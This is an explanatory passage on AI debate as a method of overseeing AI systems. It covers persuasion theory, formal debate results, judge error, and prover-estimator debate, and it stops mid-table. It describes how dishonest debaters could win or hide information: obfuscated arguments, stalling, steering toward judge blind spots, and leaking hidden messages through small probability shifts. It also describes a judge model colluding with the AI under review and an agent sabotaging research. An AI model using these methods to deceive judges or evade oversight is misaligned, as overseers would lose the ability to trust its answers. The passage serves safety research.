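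Kamenica and Gentzkow's model requires the prosecutor to report every result. This may seem unrealistic, but they show that an adviser cannot gain more from a rational judge under other rules of communication, so the model gives an upper bound on the adviser's gain. On average, a rational judge never does worse than if she had ignored the adviser. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, the audience may not be fully rational.

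### What an opponent adds

The natural remedy is to add a defence lawyer. Suppose first that both lawyers know the facts and can prove them, and that they can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied advocates of this kind, and Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the result in *Competition in Persuasion*. If, whatever the truth is, at least one advocate wants it known, then the only equilibrium is full disclosure. (In an equilibrium, no advocate can gain by changing strategy alone.) In court, the prosecutor will prove guilt if the defendant is guilty, and the defence will prove innocence otherwise. AI debaters assigned opposing answers have the right incentives for this, but the result also requires a proof that the judge can check, so it doesn't cover a debater who is right for reasons the judge can't follow.

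Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, analysed advocates who start out knowing no more than the judge and choose which investigations to run, as the prosecutor did. Each can commission any test at no cost, and can add to the other's evidence but not remove it. If the judge's credence in guilt is at least 50 per cent but short of certainty, she will convict, so the defence can only gain from a further test that might clear the defendant. If her credence is below 50 per cent but above 0, she will acquit, so the prosecutor can only gain from a further test that might incriminate the defendant. One lawyer or the other therefore wants more evidence until the judge is certain, so together they reveal everything.

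Opposed interests do not guarantee full disclosure. Suppose each lawyer were paid in proportion to the judge's credence in their side, rather than according to the verdict. A further test would leave her credence unchanged on average, so neither lawyer would expect to gain from one, and revealing nothing would be as stable as revealing everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica obtain full disclosure from opposed advocates only when payoffs are sufficiently non-linear in the judge's credence. This problem is less serious for AI debaters that already know the answer, because the one defending the truth can expect a fair test to help it.

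Competition can also reduce disclosure. In *Competition in Persuasion*, two companies each sell a drug that works well for one consumer in five. Half of the consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company lets consumers find out whether its drug suits them, each sells to 25 per cent of consumers. If both do, each sells to 34 per cent. If only one does, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival to 40, because most consumers learn that the first company's drug is wrong for them. Neither company therefore discloses anything, although both would reveal everything if they colluded.

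If each company could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition can't produce less information than collusion, whatever the advocates want, if and only if the advocates satisfy Blackwell-connectedness. This condition requires that each advocate, whatever the others reveal, can alone bring about any more informative outcome that the group could achieve. Debaters who have read the same story and can attack each other's answers come closer to meeting it than drug companies that can test only their own products. When rivals can disclose only facts about their own proposals, *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but full disclosure arises only in the limit of infinitely many.

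These results assume that the advocates act simultaneously. If they take turns, as debaters often do, each may keep quiet for fear of prompting the others to reveal something worse. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found in the laboratory that adding a second sender increased the total information revealed and the receiver's payoff, but the senders still did not reveal everything.

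### Debates with a limited number of arguments

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model AI debates in which both debaters know the state of the world. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the true one. A debate promotes the truth if this error is zero whenever both debaters play optimally. Kovařík and Carey also define weaker versions, in which the error stays below some limit, either in every possible world or on average.

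Their main results concern a simple case called feature debate. The world is a long list of features with values between 0 and 1, and the true answer is some function of them that also lies between 0 and 1. An argument reveals the value of one feature. Kovařík and Carey leave out lying, since the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for the features, hears up to N arguments from each side, and updates on each feature revealed. A debater scores by giving an answer closer to the judge's final estimate than its opponent's answer is.

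If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, the debate promotes the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. This is no longer guaranteed if the answer depends on one more feature. Suppose each debater can reveal ten facts, and a claim is true only if eleven facts all hold, each of which the judge initially thought almost impossible. An honest debater can establish ten of them, but the judge will still expect the eleventh to be false. If the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts, the judge's error can be as large as 1.

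In another example, the question is whether an odd number of the eleven features are switched on, when each is equally likely to be on or off. The chance stays at 50 per cent until the judge has seen all eleven, so both debaters do best to answer "50 per cent", which gives an average error of one half. The judge makes no mistake but ends up like judge A, calibrated and useless. If all the features are on but the judge expects each to be off, every feature revealed reverses the judge's confident opinion, and the last speaker wins.

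A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the question. The two cancel out in the judge's initial estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the honest one must spend a turn, or several in harder versions, revealing the fix.

They suggest testing for such failures by reversing the order of the speakers. If this changes the scores a lot, the debate is probably not promoting the truth. The test is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a debate can pass it and still leave the judge with a wrong estimate. In the examples of the eleven facts and the odd number, the judge reaches the same wrong estimate whoever speaks last.

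Debate does better when each argument is independent evidence about the answer. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so each side does best by presenting its strongest arguments, and the order of speakers makes no difference. The remaining error depends on the balance of the evidence that the two sides had no time to present. Suppose the odds start even. One side has two arguments with a likelihood ratio of 10 each, and the other has ten with a ratio of 2 each. The full evidence gives the first side odds of 100:1,024, or a probability of 9 per cent. If each side has time for only two arguments, the odds are 100:4, and the judge gives the first side a probability of 96 per cent.

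Short debates are more accurate if later features matter much less than earlier ones. Kovařík and Carey consider a question in which the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, with each argument revealing one binary digit of a feature. After a hundred rounds, the error is below a thousandth, even though an unlimited number of features may be relevant.

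### When the judge does not know how advocates chose the evidence

The judge who reached 96 per cent treated the four arguments as if they had been picked at random. Kovařík and Carey build this simplification into their model. Such a judge would be calibrated if features were picked at random, but can be badly miscalibrated when advocates choose them.

The courtroom judge avoided this error only because she knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation. If she wrongly believed that it incriminated only one innocent defendant in ten, she would give an incriminating result a likelihood ratio of 10 and reach a credence of 81 per cent, when only half of the incriminated defendants were guilty. If the prosecutor then incriminated everyone, she would convict all 1,000 defendants and be right 30 per cent of the time, much worse than if she had ignored him. She could detect the problem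 without learning who was guilty, because every result would be incriminating when she expected only 37 per cent to be. But this check requires many cases and a definite expectation of how often results will be incriminating, and someone questioning an AI consultant about a single claim usually has neither.

Real judges fall short of the ideal in other ways. They have limited attention, so an advocate can hide an opponent's evidence among useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica rule this out by assuming that the judge processes everything without effort. Kovařík and Carey mention judges who start from the wrong probabilities, and debaters who find the equivalent of a software bug in a human judge or use bribes and threats. Experimenters have also measured biases in how people weigh arguments.

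One response is to let the judge choose what to look at. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. Their example is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. Suppose a bad schedule violates at least ten of 200 requirements. Each check then has at least a 5 per cent chance of finding a violation, and at most 21 per cent of bad schedules pass thirty checks. If good schedules always pass, then passing all thirty has a likelihood ratio of at least 4.6 in favour of the schedule being good, and the AI system can't reduce that ratio by choosing its words. Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error, which means that adding checks causes more good schedules to be rejected. An organiser who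 wrongly fails a sound entry one time in fifty will reject 45 per cent of good schedules over thirty checks. Many claims also do not break down into requirements that a person can sample.

### Reaching the right verdict and steering other beliefs

Even when a debate always produces the right verdict, debaters still have some choice about how to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that debaters can use this choice for other purposes. They distinguish a debater's task objective, such as winning, from a latent objective, which is some further effect on the judge. For example, a debater might prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but may also form a view about maintenance that nobody debated.

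In a simpler example, a program searches a list for any marked entry, and one half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. Every entry it returns is a correct answer. But the returned entry is three times as likely to come from a given half if that half has more marked entries than if it has fewer, so each correct answer also gives unrequested evidence about which half has more.

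Holland and colleagues prove a similar result for a protocol in which one debater works through a long computation, stating a probability at each step, and an opponent can dispute any step before the judge. The first debater shifts every probability slightly up or down, depending on whether a hidden hypothesis is true. If the shifts are small enough, an honest opponent will almost never have grounds for a challenge, and the first debater wins about as often as it would with honest probabilities. The information about the hypothesis in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until it reaches a substantial share of the total.

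This leak can be slow. The shifts the theorem guarantees are safe for the debater are smaller than 1/2,400, and telling apart two coins that differ by so little takes on the order of a million tosses. The theorem also measures how much the transcript reveals, not how far it misleads. The shifts depend on whether the hypothesis is true, so a rational judge who understood them would become better informed about it. The bridge example is more troubling, because a judge who took the selected evidence at face value could be right about the bridge and wrong about the maintenance.

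As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a persistent shift in the average of the stated probabilities over many steps, even when no single step is far enough off to dispute. In their analysis, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while a debater who shifts the probabilities by a constant amount large enough for the averaging to detect wins less than 1 per cent of the time. Averaging over more steps catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. Averaging also catches only shifts in a consistent direction, so a debater that alternated the direction in a prearranged pattern could still pass information to anyone who knew the pattern.

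## What the guarantees of debate assume about the judge

The courtroom judge in the theory of persuasion reasons perfectly about whatever the advocates show her. The formal guarantees of debate require much less reasoning from the judge. The debaters break a hard question into easier ones, and the judge rules only on one small enough for it to handle, but the proofs assume that it rules correctly.

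### A debate as one path through a tree

Irving and colleagues pictured all the possible arguments about a question as a tree. Each answer is a branch, each reply to it is a smaller branch, and the leaves are statements simple enough for the judge to assess. The right answer may depend on the whole tree, which is far too large to read. With ten possible statements per turn and six turns, there are already a million paths, and a debate follows just one. If both debaters play as well as possible, the side that wins on this path would also win if someone examined every path.

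To work out how much a judge could oversee in this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program, H, that reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H has to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Without help, H can answer only the questions it can work out for itself, a class that computer scientists call P. If an AI system supplies a solution for H to check, like a completed sudoku, the class becomes NP. Now let Alice argue for "yes" and Bob for "no" on a question q, with one statement each. Alice wins if

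there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets debate settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers. The designer of the debate takes the predicate H in that formula as the judge. This judge has little time, but it is never wrong because the designer picked it to fit the problem, which nobody can do with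 a human judge.

Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy and left it to experiments to show whether people are good enough judges. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that the result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of oversight should focus on what AI systems can learn, though it calls it "tempting" to conclude that a human could supervise AI systems that solve PSPACE problems.

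### What one wrong ruling can do

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem with counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 32 primes from 0 to 127, when there are actually 31. She must then say how many there are in each half of the range. There are 18 in the lower half and 13 in the upper, so to reach 32 she has to lie about at least one half. Say she claims 18 and 14. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after seven splits they are arguing about a single number. If Alice lied about 91, the judge only has to decide whether 91 is prime, and Alice loses because it is 7 times 13.

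Many people would guess that 91 is prime. If the judge believes this, and is right about the other 127 numbers, Alice wins with her false answer. If she honestly says 31, she loses, because Bob can keep pointing to the half that contains 91 until the judge rules that she has left out a prime. Optimal play therefore always produces the wrong count, even though the judge is wrong about fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers.

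In a sense the debate still works perfectly, since 32 is exactly how many of these numbers the judge would call prime.

Later theorists made the human's role explicit by replacing the program chosen to fit the problem with a human oracle, meaning human judgement consulted on the small questions at which a debate ends. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. For example, a rater might see only a few sentences of a legal contract, whatever its length. In one proof in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the verifier checks only the single place where one debater, Bob, alleges an error. This saves a great deal of human effort, but the outcome depends on very few human judgements. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Have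 a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box that the protocol can query but not examine.

Some of these models allow for noise. In the version Holland and colleagues use, the oracle may answer the same question differently each time, with each answer independent of the others. When Bob disputes a probability Alice has stated, the verifier can ask the oracle many times and average the answers. But the model treats the oracle's long-run average as the correct value. If 70 per cent of people would accept a false statement, asking more people gives a more precise estimate of that percentage but doesn't correct their error.

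### Accelerating an ideal process

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describe how a developer might use such theorems to argue that a real system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours at a time, then sends out something like a research paper.

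The developer would have to defend four claims. The first is that debate training has brought the agent close to the best possible play. The second is that an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The third is that continued training keeps that fraction small during deployment. The fourth is that the agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

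The judge matters most to the second claim. The developer needs debate because it can't check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an ideal process, M, which constructs every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule at the end of each line of argument. M is far too large to run. The developer would argue that debate gives the same answers as M, or as M with slightly altered inputs, and that those answers are true for most tasks.

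A mathematical proof could support the first part. The main threat to it is an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time.

No theorem about the protocol can support the second part, because that part depends on the world and on people. Buhl and colleagues divide the second part into three requirements, on M's structure, inputs, and stability under small changes.

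Structure can fail even if every human ruling is correct. Suppose Alice argues that a new training method makes an AI system's answers mostly right, because the method makes the system reliable and reliable systems are mostly right. In the first sub-claim "reliable" means giving the same answer each time, and in the second it means giving accurate answers. A judge who sees either sub-claim alone, with its definition, will correctly accept it. Because M consults judges only at the ends of the paths, nobody may notice that the word changed meaning. Some truths may also have no step-by-step argument, for example when an experienced researcher correctly senses that a project is not worth pursuing.

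The inputs to M are the judges' rulings, and Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good rulings will be among the hardest parts of the case.

### True according to the oracle and true of the world

M(H) is the answer M gives when it consults the human oracle H, and M(T) is the answer it would give with an imaginary oracle T that is always right. In the prime example, M(H) is 32 and M(T) is 31. When its conditions hold, a debate protocol's guarantee is that the debate will produce M(H), which is correct relative to H. The guarantee extends to the truth about the world only if M(T) is true and M(H) agrees with it, so H must be accurate enough on M's questions that its mistakes don't change M's answer.

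For some questions, the difference between the two kinds of correctness may hardly matter. If someone asks where they would like to go on holiday, the right answer is arguably whatever they would conclude after hearing every argument. But whether a piece of software has a security flaw doesn't depend on what anyone would conclude. Buhl and colleagues restrict their case to research questions that exclude value judgements, so they need correctness about the world.

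The guarantees assume almost nothing about the judge's calibration. In the original theorem, H outputs 1 or 0 and never states a credence. The judge does have to track the truth, and doing so well on average is not enough. The judge whose only mistake was to call 91 prime accepts every prime and rejects about 99 per cent of the other numbers, giving a Youden's J of 0.99, but still gets the count wrong every time.

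### Random and systematic errors

Whether a judge's errors do lasting damage depends less on their number than on whether they recur. Suppose a judge errs at random in 10 per cent of debates. An honest debater then beats a liar 90 per cent of the time, and training that rewards wins pushes both debaters towards honesty. If the judge errs at random in 40 per cent of debates, the honest debater still wins 60 per cent of the time, so training still pushes towards honesty, but more weakly, and needs more debates. This is why Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

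Now suppose another judge is always right on nine kinds of question and always wrong on a tenth, where the truth conflicts with a common intuition. If the ten kinds are equally common, this judge is also wrong 10 per cent of the time. But the liar always wins on the tenth kind, so training teaches the debaters to lie on those questions, and further training reinforces the lying.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly and taking the majority ruling improves accuracy only if the judge's errors vary between rulings. If a judge has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right each time it considers a question, a majority of 25 rulings will be wrong about four times in 10,000. If it is instead always right on 80 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, as often as a single ruling. Both judges are 80 per cent accurate on average,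 but only the first tracks the truth on each question.

Asking 25 different people helps only if they make different mistakes. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges to reduce belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. However, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that people's biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. UK AISI's companion list, *Cognitive Science*, asks whether giving less weight to unconfident or poorly calibrated raters would improve training. That should help with errors people half suspect they are making, but a judge who is sure that 91 is prime would keep full weight on that question.

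A judge's random errors can average out in training, which uses many debates. But someone who relies on a single verdict from a judge with 10 per cent random error still has a 10 per cent chance of being misled.

### Two bounds on the judge's error

People don't have time to judge every training debate, so a developer would train a model to imitate their judgements. Buhl and colleagues therefore need a bound on the systematic error of the human judgements with respect to reality, and another on the systematic error of the model with respect to the human judgements.

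The two bounds can be added together. If people are wrong on at most 1 per cent of a set of questions, and the simulation disagrees with them on at most 2 per cent, then the simulation is wrong on at most 3 per cent. A perfect simulation would inherit all of the human errors. The simulation's disagreement with people is much easier to measure than people's own error rate, because a developer can show the same debate to a person and to the model, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Low disagreement is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is comparing it with a person. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about a simulated judge that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

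For the first gap, they suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the human judges' rulings. But people who judge well in mathematics may not judge well elsewhere, and nobody knows how low the judges' error has to be.

The fourth claim in the safety case shows why the size of the error matters. Buhl and colleagues don't know where the judges will fail, so they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and needs 20 bad ones to sabotage a project. If 0.1 per cent of its actions are bad, it will take about one bad action per run, which is far too few, but at 5 per cent it will take about 50. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques don't support a strong argument of this kind.

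### Allowing for errors in unknown places

A developer who can't remove systematic errors might instead design a debate that tolerates them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that the human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The fraction depends on how often each question comes up, so the assumption also needs a distribution μ over questions.

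Irving then lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate consults the oracle on a question in this set, Bob can overwrite the answer with anything he likes. If Alice's false claim depends on the oracle's mistakes, Bob can pick the questions where those mistakes occur and put in the right answers. The designer doesn't need to know where the mistakes are, as long as Bob does.

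Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that survives any set of changes he is allowed to make. Irving concludes that, with unlimited debaters, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. The debate therefore resembles the very cautious judge, whose acceptance is good evidence that a claim is true but whose rejection is much weaker evidence that it is false.

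In the example of counting primes, let ε be 1 per cent, with every number from 0 to 127 equally likely. Bob can then overwrite the judge's answer for only one number, because two would make up 1.6 per cent of the total, which exceeds ε. He can correct the judge about 91, which defeats the false claim that there are 32 primes. He can also defeat the true claim that there are 31 by altering the answer for some other number. But Alice can win if she says that there are between 29 and 33, because the judge's mistake and Bob's alteration together can change the count by at most two.

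Li and colleagues give an example closer to real research, in which a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 50 papers do, one wrong ruling by the judge could overturn the claim. If she says that 66 do, it would take 17 wrong rulings. Under their protocol, Alice loses if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors, as it is with 50 papers. This rule makes sense when each ruling is fuzzy, but it would not protect against a bias that made the judge misread 17 papers for the same reason.

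A list of every question Bob wants to overwrite would also be too large to write down. Irving instead stores a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the question but before they start arguing. Whenever a question comes up for the oracle, the protocol restarts Cliff from the snapshot and asks whether Bob may overwrite the answer. To check that Cliff doesn't say yes too often, the protocol tests him on questions drawn from μ. With ε at 1 per cent, he should say yes to about ten in 1,000. But Cliff may need to have worked out in advance where a long debate could go wrong, and Irving doesn't yet see how to avoid this. UK AISI still lists as an open problem whether debaters in newer protocols could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

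### Questions people ask and questions debaters ask

Irving distinguishes two distributions on which the error can be measured. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. These can be very different, because debaters have an incentive to steer towards questions on which the judge will side with them.

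Suppose 1 per cent of natural questions are tricky, and the judge gets 90 per cent of these wrong but only about one in 1,000 of the rest. Suppose also that, after training, dishonest debaters steer 60 per cent of debates to a tricky question.

| Kind of question | Natural questions | Judge wrong | Debaters' questions | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricky | 100 | 90 | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 10 | 4,000 | 4 |
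| Total | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 10,000 | 5,404 (54%) |

The judge is no worse at either kind of question than before, but its error rate has risen from 1 per cent to 54 per cent. If training makes no question more than k times as common as it was, the error rate can grow at most k-fold. Here k is 60, so the judge could have been wrong at most 60 per cent of the time. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent this way, a developer would have to show that no question had become more than five times as common.

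The choice of distribution also determines what Bob can achieve by overwriting answers. If his 1 per cent allowance is measured over natural questions, he can correct all 100 of the judge's mistakes, which are exactly 1 per cent of the total. But he could instead use it to overwrite the answer to every tricky question, and an honest Alice whose argument depended on one would lose. If the allowance is measured over the debaters' questions, he can overwrite only 1 per cent of the judge's answers, far too few to correct the 54 per cent that are wrong. Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one.

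Errors concentrated in this way in a small experiment by Irving and colleagues. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits, one of them falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. In debates, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only the pixels that made up the digit, so an honest one couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

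Debate still raised the judge's accuracy from 59 to 89 per cent, because the honest debater was also choosing what the judge saw, and its choices helped more than the liar's choices hurt. A judge can therefore be more accurate overall even when its errors are concentrated, but a developer who had tested this judge only on random pixels would not have known which lies to expect. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same danger in AI-generated safety research, where optimisation favours the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

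### How to choose ε

Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI alignment, raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. One was that nobody can measure ε without ground truth. Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers to check people's answers against.

Irving replied that in some cases, more resources can produce more accurate answers, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time. Comparing these answers with ordinary judgements would give some idea of ε if μ were known, which Irving conceded is hard. The comparison misses any error that the experts share with the judges. If judges are wrong on 100 questions in 10,000, and the experts correct 60 of these but repeat the other 40, ε will appear to be 0.6 per cent when it is really 1 per cent.

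Dai also objected that Bob may need to overwrite very little to win. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of those the oracle could give, so Bob can overwrite them all, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. The same could happen with the 99 papers if they are a small enough part of everything people might ask a judge about. Irving's reply did not address this objection. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too crude, because tired judges make scattered mistakes while manipulated ones make predictable mistakes.

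Irving's other suggestion was that developers raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the largest error rate that the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but the judges' real error rate may be higher. If debates about safety research stopped making progress when ε reached 0.5 per cent, and the judges were wrong on 1 per cent of questions, Bob could correct at most half of their errors.

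## Protocols in which a debater states probabilities

An honest debater can lose because nobody can find the flaw in a false argument, even when the human oracle rules correctly on every question it receives. Prover-estimator debate addresses this by having one debater, the prover, make the argument while the other, the estimator, only states how likely each part of it is to be true. The estimator's probabilities have to be calibrated in a demanding sense, but the estimator doesn't need to know which parts are false.

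### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, with human judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that the honest side could not locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In the simplest example, Alice and Bob debate whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find those. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. Both debaters know this, because both can run the test, but neither knows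 which one.

In an ordinary debate, Bob has to choose a subclaim to attack. If the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges, he has one chance in ten of choosing the range that contains it. Alice then splits that range into ten smaller ones, and after six splits his chance of having chosen correctly every time is one in a million. If he chooses wrongly at any split, the debate ends at a true statement, the judge correctly accepts it, and Alice wins.

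Bob can protest that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a liar can say the same about an honest argument. The judge will find every step they check right in an honest argument, and almost every step right in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain why factors are much harder to find than mistakes in a proof. They found no such difference that the honest side could point to in the physics debates. Honest arguments could also be very long. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

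Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false: the second if A is true, and the first if it isn't. She can support each assertion with two more in the same way. After ten levels her argument has 1,024 final steps, only one of which is false, and she doesn't know which.

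The debaters in these experiments could already state probabilities. Barnes and Christiano noticed that if the judge just picks the better answer, a debater who claims 99.99 per cent certainty will beat one who honestly says 98 per cent, 98 times out of 100. They therefore used a proper scoring rule. Under a logarithmic rule, the overconfident debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. This rewarded honest uncertainty on each question, but the judge still could not tell an honest "there is a small chance that any given step is wrong" from a dishonest one.

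### How a prover-estimator debate runs

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, Bob states the probability that each is true, and Alice chooses which one to examine next. Because Bob no longer makes that choice, he never has to find the flaw in Alice's argument.

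The debate opens with Alice answering the question yes or no and Bob giving a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol then draws a yes or a no at random with Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer. Each later round has the same steps:

1. Alice bets on whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims, q.
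3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. He can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would then be true.
5. Alice wins or loses money on her bet, and picks a subclaim to be the next round's claim.

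The payment on the bet is

weight of the round × bet × (1 or 0, as the claim comes out true or false − Bob's earlier probability),

where the bet is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose Bob gave a claim 30 per cent and Alice bet that this was too low. If Bob then gives probabilities for the subclaims that make the claim 90 per cent likely, Alice gains 0.6 on average, times the weight. Had she bet that 30 per cent was too high, she would have lost the same amount. Bob pays whatever Alice gains.

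After the last split, the human oracle rules on the one remaining claim. Alice bets on Bob's probability for it as before, but the oracle's ruling replaces the random draw.

The designer sets a factor ρ, and the weight is multiplied by ρ each round. If ρ is 4 and Alice splits the claim twice, the opening payment has a weight of 1/64, the two bets on consistency have weights of 1/16 and 1/4, and the bet that the oracle settles has a weight of 1. The rising weights discourage Bob from lying at the start and drifting back to the truth before the oracle rules, because he would then be inconsistent in a round where the penalty for a mistake is larger than what he gained from the original lie.

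### From calibration to indistinguishability

Ordinary calibration would not protect Bob from these bets. Suppose half of Alice's subclaims are true and Bob gives each a probability of 50 per cent. He is perfectly calibrated, but if Alice knows which subclaims are true, she can bet "too low" on them and win half a point each time.

A stricter requirement is that Bob be calibrated within many groups of claims as well as overall. Suppose 80 per cent of the subclaims about arithmetic are true and 20 per cent of those about history are. Bob now fails if he says 50 per cent every time, because that number is wrong within each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2018 and called it multicalibration. The groups can overlap, and they can include every group that a computation of limited size could identify.

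Outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021, generalises this from groups to tests. A test looks at a claim, at Bob's probability for it, and at an outcome, "true" or "false". Sometimes the outcome is the real one, and sometimes it comes from a random draw using Bob's probability. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the test returns a number between −1 and 1, and Bob passes if, for every test f in some chosen class,

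| average of f with real outcomes − average of f with simulated outcomes | < δ,

where δ is a small tolerance.

Calibration is a special case. Suppose Bob gives 100 of 1,000 claims a probability of 80 per cent, and only 60 of those 100 are true. One test returns 1 when Bob said 80 per cent and the outcome is "true", and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.08 on simulated outcomes and 0.06 on real ones, so Bob fails if δ is below 0.02. Restricting the test to arithmetic claims checks his calibration on arithmetic.

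At the other extreme, the class might include a test that computes the correct answer to every claim and returns 1 when the outcome matches it. Real outcomes would always match, but outcomes simulated from Bob's probabilities would match reliably only if those probabilities were close to 100 per cent for true claims and 0 for false ones, so Bob would have to know the answers. How closely Bob's probabilities must track the truth therefore depends on what the tests can compute.

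### Why the estimator does not need to know the answers

Alice tests Bob's probabilities when she bets and when she chooses which subclaim to examine. If she could reliably make money this way, her choices would distinguish his probabilities from the truth. She therefore can't reliably make money if his probabilities pass every test that consists of asking her a few questions and doing a little arithmetic. His probability for a false subclaim has to reflect that it is false if Alice knows it is, but not otherwise.

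In the prime example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the false one, so he gives each a 90 per cent probability of being true. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim Alice picks is true, and Bob is off by only 1/10. If she splits that subclaim into ten more, Bob gives each new one a 1 per cent chance of being false and is usually off by only 1/100. The table shows what Alice earns if the oracle rules at that point and she has bet that Bob's probability is too low.

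| Splits | Bob's probability | Subclaim is true | Subclaim is false | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | gains 0.10 (nine times in 10) | loses 0.90 (once in 10) | 0 |
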